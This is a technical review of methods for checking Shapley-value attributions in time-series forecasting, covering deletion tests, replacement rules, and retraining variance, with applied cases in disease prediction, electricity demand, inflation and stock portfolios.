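Without a planted answer, researchers check attributions indirectly. They delete the inputs with the most credit and see whether the forecasts get worse. They also see whether the attribution changes when they recompute it with a different replacement rule or a retrained model.

### The deletion test

The test goes as follows:

1. Rank the inputs by their credit.
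2. Delete the highest-ranked batch by writing other numbers in its place.
3. Run the forecaster and record its performance.
4. Delete the next batch and repeat until no inputs are left.

If the ranking is good, performance should fall early. The insertion test runs the other way, restoring the highest-ranked inputs first.

Zhao and colleagues delete a tenth of the cells at each step and score a ranking by

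$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1} - U_j),$$

where $U_j$ is the performance after step $j$, rescaled to be 1 with all cells and 0 with none. Early losses count most. The score is 1 if the first deletion removes the forecaster's whole advantage over having no inputs, and 0.45 if each step removes a tenth of it. It can exceed 1 only if the forecaster at some step does worse than with no inputs at all.

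Like the attribution, step 2 needs a replacement rule. If both use the training mean, the test partly checks the attribution against its own procedure.

Rankings can even be trained for the test. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to output rankings that do well on insertion and deletion for image models. On average, these rankings scored higher than those from existing methods.

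Shapley values are not designed to optimize this score, but ranking inputs by them sometimes does. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that the Shapley order is optimal when the inputs' effects add up. It may not be optimal when inputs have joint effects. Suppose three inputs alone raise the forecast by 3, 2 and 1, but the first two together raise it by 1.5 less than their sum. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Restoring them in that order raises the forecast by a total of 3, then 3.5, then 4.5, while swapping the last two raises it faster, by 3, then 4, then 4.5. Squared loss creates joint effects even in a linear forecaster, so the guarantee does not cover loss-based rankings.

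### Beating a random order

The easiest comparison is with deleting inputs at random. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) ran both tests on a neural network that forecasts grocery sales. On 30 randomly chosen series, deleting inputs in order of credit changed the forecasts faster than deleting them in random order (p < 0.001).

The advantage varied between series, with an average of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.24. If it were normally distributed, the ranking would do worse than random on nearly one series in five. The test also may not have evaluated the paper's proposed method, which reveals groups of inputs in one fixed order. The tested rankings seem to come from a gradient-based SHAP estimator instead, since the results depend on that estimator's random background sample.

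*NVExplain* (2026) compared several methods by replacing the past time steps each ranked highest with the dataset mean. A method passed at a horizon step if the forecast moved enough. On the transformer-temperature data, TimeSHAP passed at 99% of horizon steps and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input, passed at 84%. Integrated gradients did better on records of influenza-like illness, passing at 76% compared with 44% for TimeSHAP. Random choices passed at 14% on the temperature data and 17% on the illness records.

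### TempShap under two deletion rules

Zhao and colleagues set a harder standard by comparing TempShap's rankings with those from leave-one-out and from PAX-TS, which perturbs one cell at a time. They trained each of three model types three times on each of three datasets, for 27 runs in all. They ranked the cells on 24 test windows and deleted them on 24 others.

They scored every ranking twice. In the main test, they replaced each deleted cell with its training mean, as TempShap did when computing the credits. In the other, they replaced it with its expected value given the remaining cells, under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training windows. Both tests used the same rankings.

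| Ranking | Median score, means | Wins over leave-one-out | Wins over PAX-TS | Median score, conditional | Wins over leave-one-out | Wins over PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap, signed | 0.93 | 26 | 24 | 0.10 | 11 | 3 |
| TempShap, absolute size | 0.90 | 16 | 16 | 0.27 | 21 | 17 |
| PAX-TS | 0.90 | 16 | – | 0.21 | 16 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.89 | – | 10 | 0.22 | – | 11 |

The signed ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 runs and PAX-TS in 24 with means, but in only 11 and 3 with conditional values. Ranking by absolute size was unremarkable with means (the paper's main results give it 14 wins over PAX-TS, not 16) but had the highest median with conditional values. Two other ways of estimating cell-level Shapley values showed the same reversal, so TempShap's sampling did not cause it.

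The wins with means are weaker evidence than the reported p-values suggest. Zhao and colleagues report p-values below one in a million and one in ten thousand, but these treat the 27 runs as independent. The runs fall into groups of three that share a dataset and a model type. Counting each of the nine combinations once gives nine wins out of nine over leave-one-out (p-value about 0.004) and eight out of nine over PAX-TS (about 0.04). The size of the advantage also varied greatly. On the weather data, the linear model's score was 1.95 with the signed ranking and 0.90 with leave-one-out, while on the transformer-temperature data all the methods nearly tied.

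Poor fill-in values don't explain the reversal either. On the transformer-temperature data, the Gaussian fill-ins were less accurate than training means in 22 of 72 checks. This never happened on the other two datasets, yet the signed ranking beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs there.

### Why the sign helps and then hurts

A score of 1.95 means that, partway through the test, the forecaster did much worse than with no inputs. Zhao and colleagues explain that, with a signed loss-based ranking, the test first deletes the cells that reduce the error and leaves those that increase it until last, so the remaining cells make the forecast worse.

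They leave the reversal as an open problem, but a small example shows one way it can arise. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates the trend in the load with $\hat y = 1.5a - 0.5b$, where $a$ is the load in the latest hour and $b$ the load in the hour before, both measured from their means. The forecaster ignores a third cell, $c$, which is unrelated to the load. Both loads and the outcome are 10 above their means, so the forecast is exact.

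With means as the baseline, the loss-based values are 150 for $a$, −50 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The signed ranking is therefore $a, c, b$, and the ranking by absolute size is $a, b, c$. For conditional deletion, suppose neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.95.

| Deleted cells take | Order | Squared error after one, two and three deletions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| their means | $a, c, b$ (signed) | 225, 225, 100 | 1.45 |
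| their means | $a, b, c$ (absolute) | 225, 100, 100 | 1.25 |
| conditional values | $a, c, b$ (signed) | 0.6, 0.6, 100 | 0.64 |
| conditional values | $a, b, c$ (absolute) | 0.6, 100, 100 | 0.80 |

When $a$ is replaced by its mean, only $-0.5b$ is left, so the model forecasts a below-average load when the load is high. The signed ranking keeps $b$ longer, which prolongs this error. When $a$ is replaced by conditional values instead, $b$ restores most of what deleting $a$ removed, because one hour's value predicts the next. Both inputs must then be deleted to make the forecast worse, and the signed ranking leaves $b$ until last.

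Leave-one-out gives 225, 25 and 0 here, so it ranks the cells in the same order as absolute size does. This fits the results, where leave-one-out did worse than the signed ranking with means but better in most runs with conditional values. In a well-fitted linear forecaster, every cell's average leave-one-out score is its squared coefficient times its variance. That can't be negative, so leave-one-out does not put cells like $b$ at the bottom.

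### What "faithful" can mean after the reversal

Authors often call an attribution faithful to the model if it does well on a deletion test. TempShap's results show that such a claim should state the deletion rule. The signed ranking is faithful when deleted cells are replaced with their means, and Zhao and colleagues limit their claim to that case.

The reversal does not show that Shapley values fail in general. The rankings came from a game that replaces inputs with their means, but the test used conditional replacement, which defines a different game. A fair test of the conditional rule would also compute the credits with conditional replacement, which the researchers did not do.

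Which test matters more depends on the use. If a grid operator's software writes in the mean whenever a sensor fails, deletion with means shows what would happen to the forecasts, including the damage from the inputs that remain. The conditional test matters more to someone who wants to know which readings contain information that the others lack. Neither test shows how well a new model would do without the deleted inputs. ROAR, which Hama and colleagues also use, retrains the model after each deletion, but its results describe the new models rather than the one in use.

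### Recomputing the credits with another rule

The replacement rule can also change the attribution itself. Zhao and colleagues recomputed their "when" profiles for the same nine combinations of dataset and model, once with marginal replacement and once with conditional replacement. The table shows how many time steps the average lag moved from its value under mean replacement. Positive numbers mean a shift towards more recent inputs.

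| Dataset | Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Recurrent network | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Weather | Transformer | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Weather | DLinear | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Oil temperature | Recurrent network | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Oil temperature | Transformer | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Oil temperature | DLinear | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Exchange rates | Recurrent network | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Exchange rates | Transformer | −0.5 | +0.3 |
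| Exchange rates | DLinear | 0.0 | +0.7 |

Most shifts are one step or less, and the top-ranked variable never changed. This is reassuring for someone who wants only a rough idea of the timing, but most of these profiles are nearly flat, so their averages could not shift much.

The exception was the recurrent network for exchange rates, whose apparent preference for recent days disappeared with conditional replacement. Its average lag was 14.3 with means, the most recent of all nine, but fell to 11.3 with conditional replacement, close to the 11.5 of a flat profile. Zhao and colleagues note that exchange rates were the least predictable dataset, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the other two models on the same data moved by less than one step.

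The random sample of background data can also affect the credit each input receives. Kim and Park redrew it ten times for one forecast per dataset and compared the resulting maps of credit. KernelSHAP on single cells varied most, while GroupSegment-SHAP and WindowSHAP, which credit larger blocks, were much steadier. Averaging over a block reduces this noise, but steadiness doesn't show that a method is useful, because a method that returned the same map for every forecast would also be steady.

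### Removing a stretch with a generator

One can also replace an absent input with a newly generated stretch of signal instead of a mean or Gaussian estimate. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for time-series classifiers, not forecasters. Its players are meaningful regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and it credits each region's features with Owen values. When a region is absent, the method draws features such as its level and peak from reference recordings, and a Gaussian process generates a curve that joins smoothly to the signal on both sides. This avoids jagged inputs, but the new stretch may not fit the rest of the recording beyond those joins.

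They scored every method under two removal rules. One regenerates the region as GRAIL does, and the other splices in replacement values without trying to make the result realistic. The score is the rank correlation between each player's credit and the change in the model's output when that player is removed.

| Data | Method | Score with regeneration | Score with splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 |
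| Synthetic signals | Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| Engine sensor | GRAIL | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Engine sensor | KernelSHAP | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Heartbeats | GRAIL | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Heartbeats | WindowSHAP | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Each method tends to score best under the removal rule closest to its own. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching-to-the-test" and conclude that faithfulness depends on the removal rule. They also say that GRAIL still wins on real data under the competitors' rule, but in their own results it trails WindowSHAP by 0.14 on heartbeats and scores near zero on the engine sensor.

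They also usefully checked the generator. If its stated uncertainty were right, a tenth of real values would fall in each tenth of its predicted distribution. The real values departed widely from this, even on datasets where GRAIL scored very well. The generator also fitted the synthetic signals worse than the heartbeats, although GRAIL scored higher on the synthetic ones. A high deletion score therefore does not show that the fill-in values are realistic, since the same generator produces both the credits and the test.

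### Segments and baselines in classifiers

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares SHAP explanations across four classifiers, five datasets and eight algorithms for cutting each series into segments, which are the players. The datasets include hand movements, eye movements and the brightness of stars.

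Cutting the series into equal lengths usually worked as well as the more elaborate algorithms or better, and took almost no computation. Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the cutting method, but their reported comparisons mainly vary the method.

Their most useful suggestion is to divide each segment's credit by its length when segments are unequal. The deletion tests rank single time points, so each point needs a credit of its own. Suppose a segment of 50 points has a credit of 10 and a segment of 5 points has a credit of 5. If every point inherits its segment's full credit, the test deletes the long segment first. Dividing by length gives 0.2 per point in the long segment and 1 per point in the short one, which reverses the order. It also makes the points' credits sum to their segment's credit again. This normalisation improved the scores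 in most cases with uneven segments and, as expected, changed almost nothing with equal ones.

The choice between zeros and the training average as the replacement for absent segments usually made little difference. Where it did, the better baseline could depend on the scoring method. For one classifier of hand movements, the average baseline scored better on a test that replaced points with the average of an opposing class, while zeros scored better on a test that mostly used random noise or means. The first test also ranks credits by absolute size, while the second ignores negative credits, so the fill-in values may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

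These findings apply only partly to forecasters. Dividing by segment length is simple arithmetic and works for any model. But a forecaster has no opposing class to supply replacement values, and a cut that preserves the shape a classifier relies on may still split up the last few hours a forecaster uses.

### Retraining the forecaster

An attribution can also change because the model changed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility (how much a price fluctuates) for S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They combined four network types with three optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training) and trained each combination 13 times. In 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, the average errors were statistically indistinguishable.

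The attributions were less alike. In recurrent networks trained with the optimizer Adam, credit was concentrated on recent days, while in those trained with the optimizer Muon, there was a distinct band of credit in the middle of the 100 days. In convolutional networks, recent days received the most credit with every optimizer, but the smaller credits for older days differed.

The forecasts differed too, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. When two networks began with identical weights and saw the data in the same order, changing the optimizer changed the forecasts by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but changed the size of the errors by less than 0.7% of the typical error. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer moved the forecasts at least 1.3 times as far as changing the initial weights did. Each optimizer used its own tuned settings, which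 may explain part of the difference.

An attribution from a single network is therefore weak evidence about which past days matter for volatility. TempShap's "when" profiles for real data come from one training run per model, so they show only what those networks relied on. Another run might give different profiles.

### Separating the model from the estimator

Two attributions can also differ because the estimator made an error. Cortesi and colleagues first explained their Transformers with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation that passes credit backwards through the network's layers. Shapley values must add up to the change in the forecast, but these credits did not, and the software warned of an unsupported layer. The forecasts themselves were fine. The team discarded the attributions and used KernelSHAP instead.

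KernelSHAP and permutation sampling guarantee that the credits add up to the right total even when they divide it badly, so a correct sum proves little, though a failed sum is good evidence of a fault. Cortesi and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with another random seed and then with twice as many coalitions. Doubling the coalitions moved at most about 1.7% of the credit between days, and the ten highest-ranked days stayed the same. They report these checks for the Transformers but not for the recurrent networks, where the differences between optimizers were most striking.

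The two sources of variation can be separated by changing one thing at a time. Rerunning the estimator on one fixed model shows the estimator's error. Retraining the model and explaining the same forecasts with the same background data shows both sources together. If the errors are independent, the variances add:

$$\text{variance across training runs} = \text{variance between models} + \text{variance of the estimator}.$$

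Suppose an input's credit has a standard deviation of 5 MW across retrained models and 3 MW across repeated estimates for one model. Differences between the models then account for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 - 9} = 4$ MW.

For most of the forecasters that Zhao and colleagues studied, sampling error is small enough for this to work well. With 32 pairs of orders, it misplaced about 2% or less of the credit in the "when" profile of the most important variable. But for the exchange-rate Transformer, it misplaced about 16%, so a difference between two training runs of that model could easily be noise.

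The choice of cases to explain also adds variation. In an experiment on tabular data, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that 37% of input pairs had an unstable order when each training run had its own test set, compared with 23% when the runs shared one.

### Checks worth running

These studies support a few practical checks:

- Run the deletion test with both means and conditional values, and name the rule beside each score.
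- Compare the ranking with leave-one-out and with a ranking by absolute size, since beating a random order is easy.
- Check that the fill-in values predict real held-out values better than the training means do.
- Recompute the attribution with another replacement rule before drawing conclusions about timing.
- Check that the credits add up. If the estimator guarantees the total, repeat the calculation with a new seed and a larger sample.
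- To draw conclusions about the data and not just one model, retrain several times and explain the same forecasts each time.

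## Applied studies: disease, electricity and inflation

In applied work, researchers can't build the right answer into the data, but they may have something else to compare the attributions with. Survival statistics show how long an illness raises the risk of death, grid engineers know a lot about what drives electricity demand, and official figures eventually show how accurate an inflation forecast was.

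### What Delphi-2M's credits measure

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, by Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), introduces Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. They built it from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on the health records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Each person's history is a sequence of events with ages attached: sex, diagnoses, and markers for body mass, smoking and drinking. The model outputs a daily rate for each of more than 1,000 diseases and for death.

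The players are the events in the history, and the payoff is the logarithm of the predicted rate of one later event. When a diagnosis is absent from a coalition, a "no event" marker takes its place. The training histories contained these markers at random, about one every five years, so the marker is not an unusual input. Sex is instead removed by entering the opposite sex. The SHAP package's PartitionExplainer computed the credits, so they are Owen values and depend on how it groups the events.

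Because the payoff is a logarithm, adding credits means multiplying their effects on the rate. If three diagnoses had credits of 1.50, 0.90 and 0.54, they would multiply the rate by about 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7, or by about 19 together. Each multiplier is therefore much like a hazard ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies a rate in conventional survival analysis.

The replacement rule determines what each credit compares. The credit for a diagnosis compares having it with not having it. The credit for smoking compares the person's smoking record with having no record, rather than with "never smoked", which has its own marker. With every event removed, the input describes someone of the opposite sex with an empty medical history. Some coalitions describe people who can't exist, such as a man with a complication of pregnancy.

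In the main analysis, the event to explain was always the last one in the person's record. Since that event really happened, this is close to loss-based attribution, but it isn't quite the same. Write $z_j$ for the log-rate of event $j$ and $\Lambda$ for the sum of all the rates. If the next event is $j$ and it comes after time $T$, the log-likelihood, which is what training should maximise, is

$$\log\frac{e^{z_j}}{\Lambda} + \left(\log\Lambda - \Lambda T\right) = z_j - \Lambda T.$$

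The fraction measures how well the model predicted which event would occur, and the bracket measures how well it predicted when. The credits divide $z_j$ but leave out $\Lambda T$, the number of events of any kind that the model expected in that time, so an input can get positive credit for raising the event's predicted rate even if it made the forecast worse. Suppose a diagnosis doubles every rate, taking the total from 0.5 to 1 event a year, and the next event comes after three years. The diagnosis gets a credit of log 2, or +0.69. But it also raises the expected number of events over those three years from 1.5 to 3, which subtracts 1.5 from the log-likelihood, for a net change of −0.81.

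### A nineteenfold risk

The paper's best-known kind of result is an explanation for a single patient. Just before doctors diagnosed pancreatic cancer, at age 68.2, a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the patient's predicted rate of that cancer 19-fold. The cancer diagnosis then raised predicted mortality almost ten thousandfold. (The paper gives the age at the mortality forecast as 63.5, which is before the cancer, so either one of the ages is wrong or the two forecasts concern different people.)

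The factor of 19 multiplies a low rate. If the rate without those diagnoses were 1 in 2,000 a year, the rate with them would be just under 1%. The patient did develop the cancer, but one case can't show how many people with similar histories and forecasts did not.

The credit also does not show that digestive disease led to the cancer. An undetected tumour can cause digestive symptoms, and doctors investigating them may record several diagnoses before they find the tumour. Shmatko and colleagues note that next-event predictions often reflect acute illness or a diagnosis that doctors are still refining over weeks or months. Hiding the last year or two of the history and recomputing the credits would test this explanation. If the 19-fold increase disappeared, the diagnoses were probably early signs of the tumour.

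### Averages over 100,639 people

The team also computed credits for 100,639 people whose records they had not used to fit the model. They averaged the credits for each pair of an earlier and a later event, using 778 diseases that occurred more than five times. Most effects raised the rate of another disease, and the largest were usually within a broad category, such as mental disorders or pregnancy and childbirth. Effects were much weaker for events more than ten years back. Those within the pregnancy category had vanished, as they should, but mental disorders still raised one another's rates.

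The average effect of disease A on disease B covers only people whose last recorded event was B. If A's effect depends on a person's other illnesses, it may differ in people with A who never developed B, so the average isn't an estimate for everyone with A.

The effects were often roughly symmetrical, with disease A raising the predicted risk of disease B about as much as B raised the predicted risk of A. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, which uses the same table of numbers to represent a disease as an input and to score it as an output. Diseases that tend to occur together get similar numbers in that table. Causal effects don't have this symmetry. For example, diabetes can damage the retina, but a damaged retina doesn't cause diabetes. The researchers warn against reading the credits as causal relationships that could be used to change a person's future health.

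### How fast the effect of septicaemia fades

The most informative outside check is how the credits change over time. According to the credits, a cancer diagnosis raises mortality for years, and the effect halves every several years. Septicaemia, a life-threatening infection of the blood, raises it sharply, but the credit soon falls to near zero.

To check this without the network, the team matched everyone with a given diagnosis to five people of the same age and sex. They estimated each group's death rate over time from the slope of the Nelson–Aalen estimator, a standard running total that adds, at each death, the fraction of people still under observation who died. Dividing the patients' smoothed rate by the matched group's shows how much more likely the patients were to die at each time after diagnosis. For septicaemia, this ratio fell in the same way as the credits.

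That is good evidence that the model learned a real pattern in the records and that the credits describe it. It is better evidence for the timing of the effect than for its size, because the matched comparison leaves all of a patient's other illnesses in the ratio, while the attribution credits them separately. Neither method shows that the danger passes for any one patient, because the frailest people die early and the survivors were probably healthier to begin with. Both methods also use the same cohort, so a fault in its records could affect both.

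### Credit for where a record came from

The UK Biobank records do have such a fault. They combine self-reports, general practice records, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries, and some of these sources are missing for many participants. If a person's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses that only hospitals make.

Suppose that hospital records exist for half of the participants. In that half, 10% have disease A and 10% have septicaemia, and the two are unrelated. Neither is recorded for anyone in the other half. Over the whole cohort, 5% of people have recorded septicaemia, but among people with recorded A the figure is 10%. An accurate model would therefore double its prediction when A appeared in the history, and a correct attribution would credit A for the increase, even though A only indicates that the person's hospital records are available.

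Delphi-2M learned patterns that reflect where its records came from. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people with other hospital records than in people without them. Septicaemia, for which 93% of diagnoses come from hospitals, had a predicted rate eight times higher in people with any other hospital data. Shmatko and colleagues grouped diseases by the source that supplied more than 65% of each disease's records, and found larger Shapley credits between diseases from the same source.

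Some of this is real, since people ill enough to be in hospital are more likely to get septicaemia, but the paper doesn't separate the real part from the artefact. The credits described the model correctly throughout, and sorting them by source helped expose the problem. But a doctor who took them as facts about disease would be wrong to an unknown degree.

Recruitment caused a further distortion. Participants mostly joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Staff also recorded smoking, drinking and body mass at recruitment, so a model could learn that mortality jumps when a smoking marker appears, even if the marker is "never smoked". To prevent this, the team moved the lifestyle markers by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They say this probably also weakens the markers' true effects,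 so a small credit for smoking in Delphi-2M is not evidence that smoking does little harm.

The paper also tested the unchanged model on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. The model ranked future patients slightly less accurately there, with an average AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. The test checked only the forecasts, not the credits. Computing the credits on the Danish records, which come mainly from a single national hospital register, would show how the model behaves without the British mixture of sources. Finding out whether the associations themselves persist would require training a new model on the Danish data.

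### Electricity: past load or the calendar?

Hertel and colleagues forecast electricity demand for the German grid operator TransnetBW. They had no known correct attributions to compare against, so they judged the results by what they knew about demand. In their forecaster, SHAPformer, which can run on partial inputs, the past week's load received the most credit, followed by the day of the week and the hour of the day. The month, temperature and holidays received less, and precipitation received almost none.

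Hertel and colleagues also explained an ordinary Transformer with the standard permutation explainer, with and without grouped inputs. This time the hour and the day of the week ranked highest, and past load got much less credit. The two forecasters were about equally accurate, with a small difference in error that was well within the variation between training runs. They conclude that the two networks learned to rely on different cues, and that attributions help to tell such models apart.

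That may be true, but, as in their synthetic test, the network and the explanation method both differ:

| Forecaster | Standard explainer | Inputs blocked inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | hour and weekday lead | not possible without masked training |
| SHAPformer | no result | past load leads |

The explanation method alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose that load is exactly the sum of an hour effect and a weekday effect, which are independent and average zero. Each effect is now 100 MW, so the past and coming loads are both 200 MW above the mean. A forecaster adds 0.2 times the past load to 0.8 times the sum of the two calendar effects, and correctly predicts 200 MW.

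| Replacement rule | Past load | Hour | Weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 40 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| Conditional | 100 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |

With marginal replacement, which the standard explainer uses, each input's credit is its own term in the formula. With conditional replacement, which SHAPformer's training approximates, the past load alone predicts all 200 MW, while the hour or the weekday alone predicts only 100. The load therefore gets the most credit, 100 MW. It would get the same credit if the forecaster did not use it at all, because the forecast would be the same in every case that can occur. So SHAPformer's ranking is decent evidence that past load carries a lot of information about future load, but weak evidence that the network depends on it when all the inputs are present.

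A simple benchmark in the same paper supports the claim about information. A forecast that repeats the value from one week earlier has a mean squared error of 0.177, in units where the load's variance is about 1. Last week's load at the same hour therefore accounts for roughly 82% of the variance without any calendar input. There is no comparable forecast from the calendar alone, so the benchmark can't show whether past load or the calendar is more informative.

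Running the standard explainer on SHAPformer would fill the gap in the table. Replacing each network's past load input with that of a different but plausible week would show how much the network relies on it.

### The December pattern

Most of SHAPformer's other patterns look sensible. The hour of day produces peaks around noon and in the evening, and weekends and holidays lower the forecast, mostly during the day. Temperature raises the forecast when days are colder than about 15°C or nights are below freezing. This agreement is reassuring but a weak test, because an accurate forecaster has to follow these patterns somehow, and conditional credits tend to show the patterns in the data whichever inputs the network uses.

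Hertel and colleagues were surprised that, in a forecast beginning on 17 December 2019, the month strongly lowered the predicted load while the holiday marker raised it on ordinary weekdays, when there was no holiday. Their explanation is that SHAPformer associates December with low demand because of the long Christmas break, so a working day in December is an exception.

In an invented example, the expected load with no inputs is 7,000 MW. Knowing only that it is December lowers this to 6,700 MW, because the day may fall in the Christmas break. Knowing only that the day is not a holiday raises it to 7,050 MW. Knowing both brings it back to 7,000 MW. The month then gets −175 MW and the holiday marker +175 MW, although the forecast is the same as with no inputs.

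The errors of another forecaster in the study, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, give some independent support for the importance of holidays in that season. They were large just before Christmas, and the model's design prevents it from using the holiday markers of later days when it forecasts earlier ones. Hertel and colleagues name this limitation as one reason for the model's poor accuracy, alongside large variation between training runs. The errors suggest that the coming holidays contain useful information, but they don't confirm how SHAPformer uses them.

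### Crediting the parts of an ensemble

Attribution is easier to trust when the players can actually be removed. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) studies an ensemble that averages three methods for turning a single price forecast into a probability distribution. The players are these methods, not the inputs. A method is left out by averaging the others, so no fill-in values are needed and no forecaster has to run on an impossible input. Only the empty coalition, which has no methods to average, still needs a value set by convention.

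The payoff comes from the continuous ranked probability score, a loss that compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual price. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. Over test periods of four and a half years in Germany and Spain, isotonic distributional regression received the most credit and conformal prediction the least. Isotonic distributional regression learns the distribution from past pairs of forecasts and prices, assuming that a higher forecast never means lower prices. Conformal prediction builds its distribution from the sizes of past errors.

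In 2023, isotonic regression's share was above 75% in both markets. But in the first part of the German test period, all three methods contributed about equally, so the share in one period does not reliably indicate the share in another. A high share can also mean that the other two methods resemble each other, because Shapley values divide credit between near-duplicates.

### Inflation: dividing the out-of-sample loss

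Economists judge a forecasting model by its out-of-sample loss, its error on months that came after the data used to fit it. They usually refit the model as new data arrive, so one evaluation covers a whole series of fitted models. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022), in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, introduced the performance-based Shapley value to divide this loss among the predictors. Its payoff can be written as

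$$v(S) = L\big(y_1,\dots,y_T;\; \hat y_1(S),\dots,\hat y_T(S)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is inflation in month $t$ and $L$ is the loss over the whole evaluation period. The forecast $\hat y_t(S)$ comes from the model fitted before month $t$, with the predictors outside $S$ averaged over its training data.

The values and the loss with no predictors, $v(\varnothing)$, add up exactly to the model's actual loss. Because the payoff is the loss itself, a negative value means that the predictor reduced the error. The method works for any model and any loss function, including those, such as the root mean squared error, that are not averages of monthly scores.

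An invented example shows how one predictor can change the forecasts more than any other and still make them less accurate. All figures are percentage-point differences from the average, and the model adds the shifts from energy prices and money growth.

| Month | Inflation | Shift from energy | Shift from money | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| 2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
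| 3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Money growth moves the forecast by 0.5 points in an average month and energy by 0.4, so an output-based ranking puts money first. The mean squared error is 0.36 with no predictors, 0.04 with energy alone, 0.61 with money alone and 0.29 with both. The performance-based values are therefore −0.32 for energy and +0.25 for money. The model beats a forecast without predictors only because energy reduces the error by more than money growth increases it.

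### When importance and accuracy disagree

Borup and colleagues applied the method to US inflation, using many predictors and a variety of machine-learning models. They compared each predictor's contribution to accuracy with its importance for the models' predictions on the training data. The original version of *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (2022) reports "important discrepancies" between the two. A 2024 revision adds a model accordance score, which measures how well the two rankings of predictors agree.

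The 2022 version uses simulations to study three possible reasons for a gap. With overfitting, the model has learned a chance pattern that doesn't recur. With a structural break, the relationship was real but has since changed, for example because a central bank adopted a new policy. With changing volatility, the relationship is stable but the predictor moves by a different amount. If a predictor has a coefficient of 0.5 and varied by 0.2 during training, it typically moved the forecast by 0.1. If it later varies by 2, it moves the same model's forecast by 1.0.

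The 2022 paper also measures importance for the out-of-sample predictions, which helps to narrow down the cause. In an unchanged linear model, a predictor that is much more important out of sample than in sample has become more volatile. If its importance is similar in and out of sample but it increases the loss, overfitting or a structural break is more likely. Checking when the loss increases could then help to distinguish the two, since a break should start at a particular time.

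These values have a better outside check than the disease and load attributions because their payoff includes actual inflation. But there is only one history of inflation to test against, and a few months can dominate the results. Under squared loss, one miss of 3 percentage points counts as much as 900 misses of 0.1. A predictor that happened to push the forecast in the right direction during one price surge could rank first for a whole decade. The values are therefore worth computing both with and without such episodes.

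*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) applies the same idea to five groups of variables built from microdata (individual records rather than published totals). The payoff is the percentage reduction in mean absolute error relative to a benchmark that already combines a forecast from past inflation with one from macroeconomic data. At each forecast horizon, the groups' values add up to the total gain from the microdata. One group contains only markers for the calendar month, so the method can show how much of the gain comes from seasonality.

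Trend inflation, the underlying rate once temporary movements have passed, is never observed, so an estimate of it has no measurable error to attribute. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) estimates the trend with a neural network and 122 monthly indicators, and divides each month's change in the estimate among nine groups of indicators, such as housing, employment and prices. When a group is treated as absent, the study sets its current and past values to the median. It replaces the past values too because the network uses attention to compare the present with earlier periods, and the absent group could otherwise still influence which periods the network uses. The credits describe what drove the estimate after the pandemic and in seven historical episodes, but they can't show whether the estimate was right.

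### From forecast errors to portfolio returns

The payoff can also be the result of a decision based on the forecast. In *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) forecast monthly returns of individual US stocks from 207 firm characteristics, using XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Each month they ranked the stocks by forecast, bought the top fifth and sold the bottom fifth short. The payoff was a measure of the portfolio's performance over the whole period from 1973 to 2021.

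One such measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the volatility of the returns. The portfolio's ratio was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the whole stock market. Four of twenty groups of characteristics accounted for 0.86 of the 1.33 gain, or 65%: risk, earnings, momentum (a stock's recent returns) and seasonal momentum (its returns in the same month of earlier years). The groups for sales and ownership made the portfolio worse.

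Output-based attribution could give quite different results here. A predictor that raised every stock's forecast by one percentage point would get substantial credit for the forecasts. But it would leave the ranking of the stocks unchanged, so adding it to any coalition with another useful predictor would not change the portfolio.

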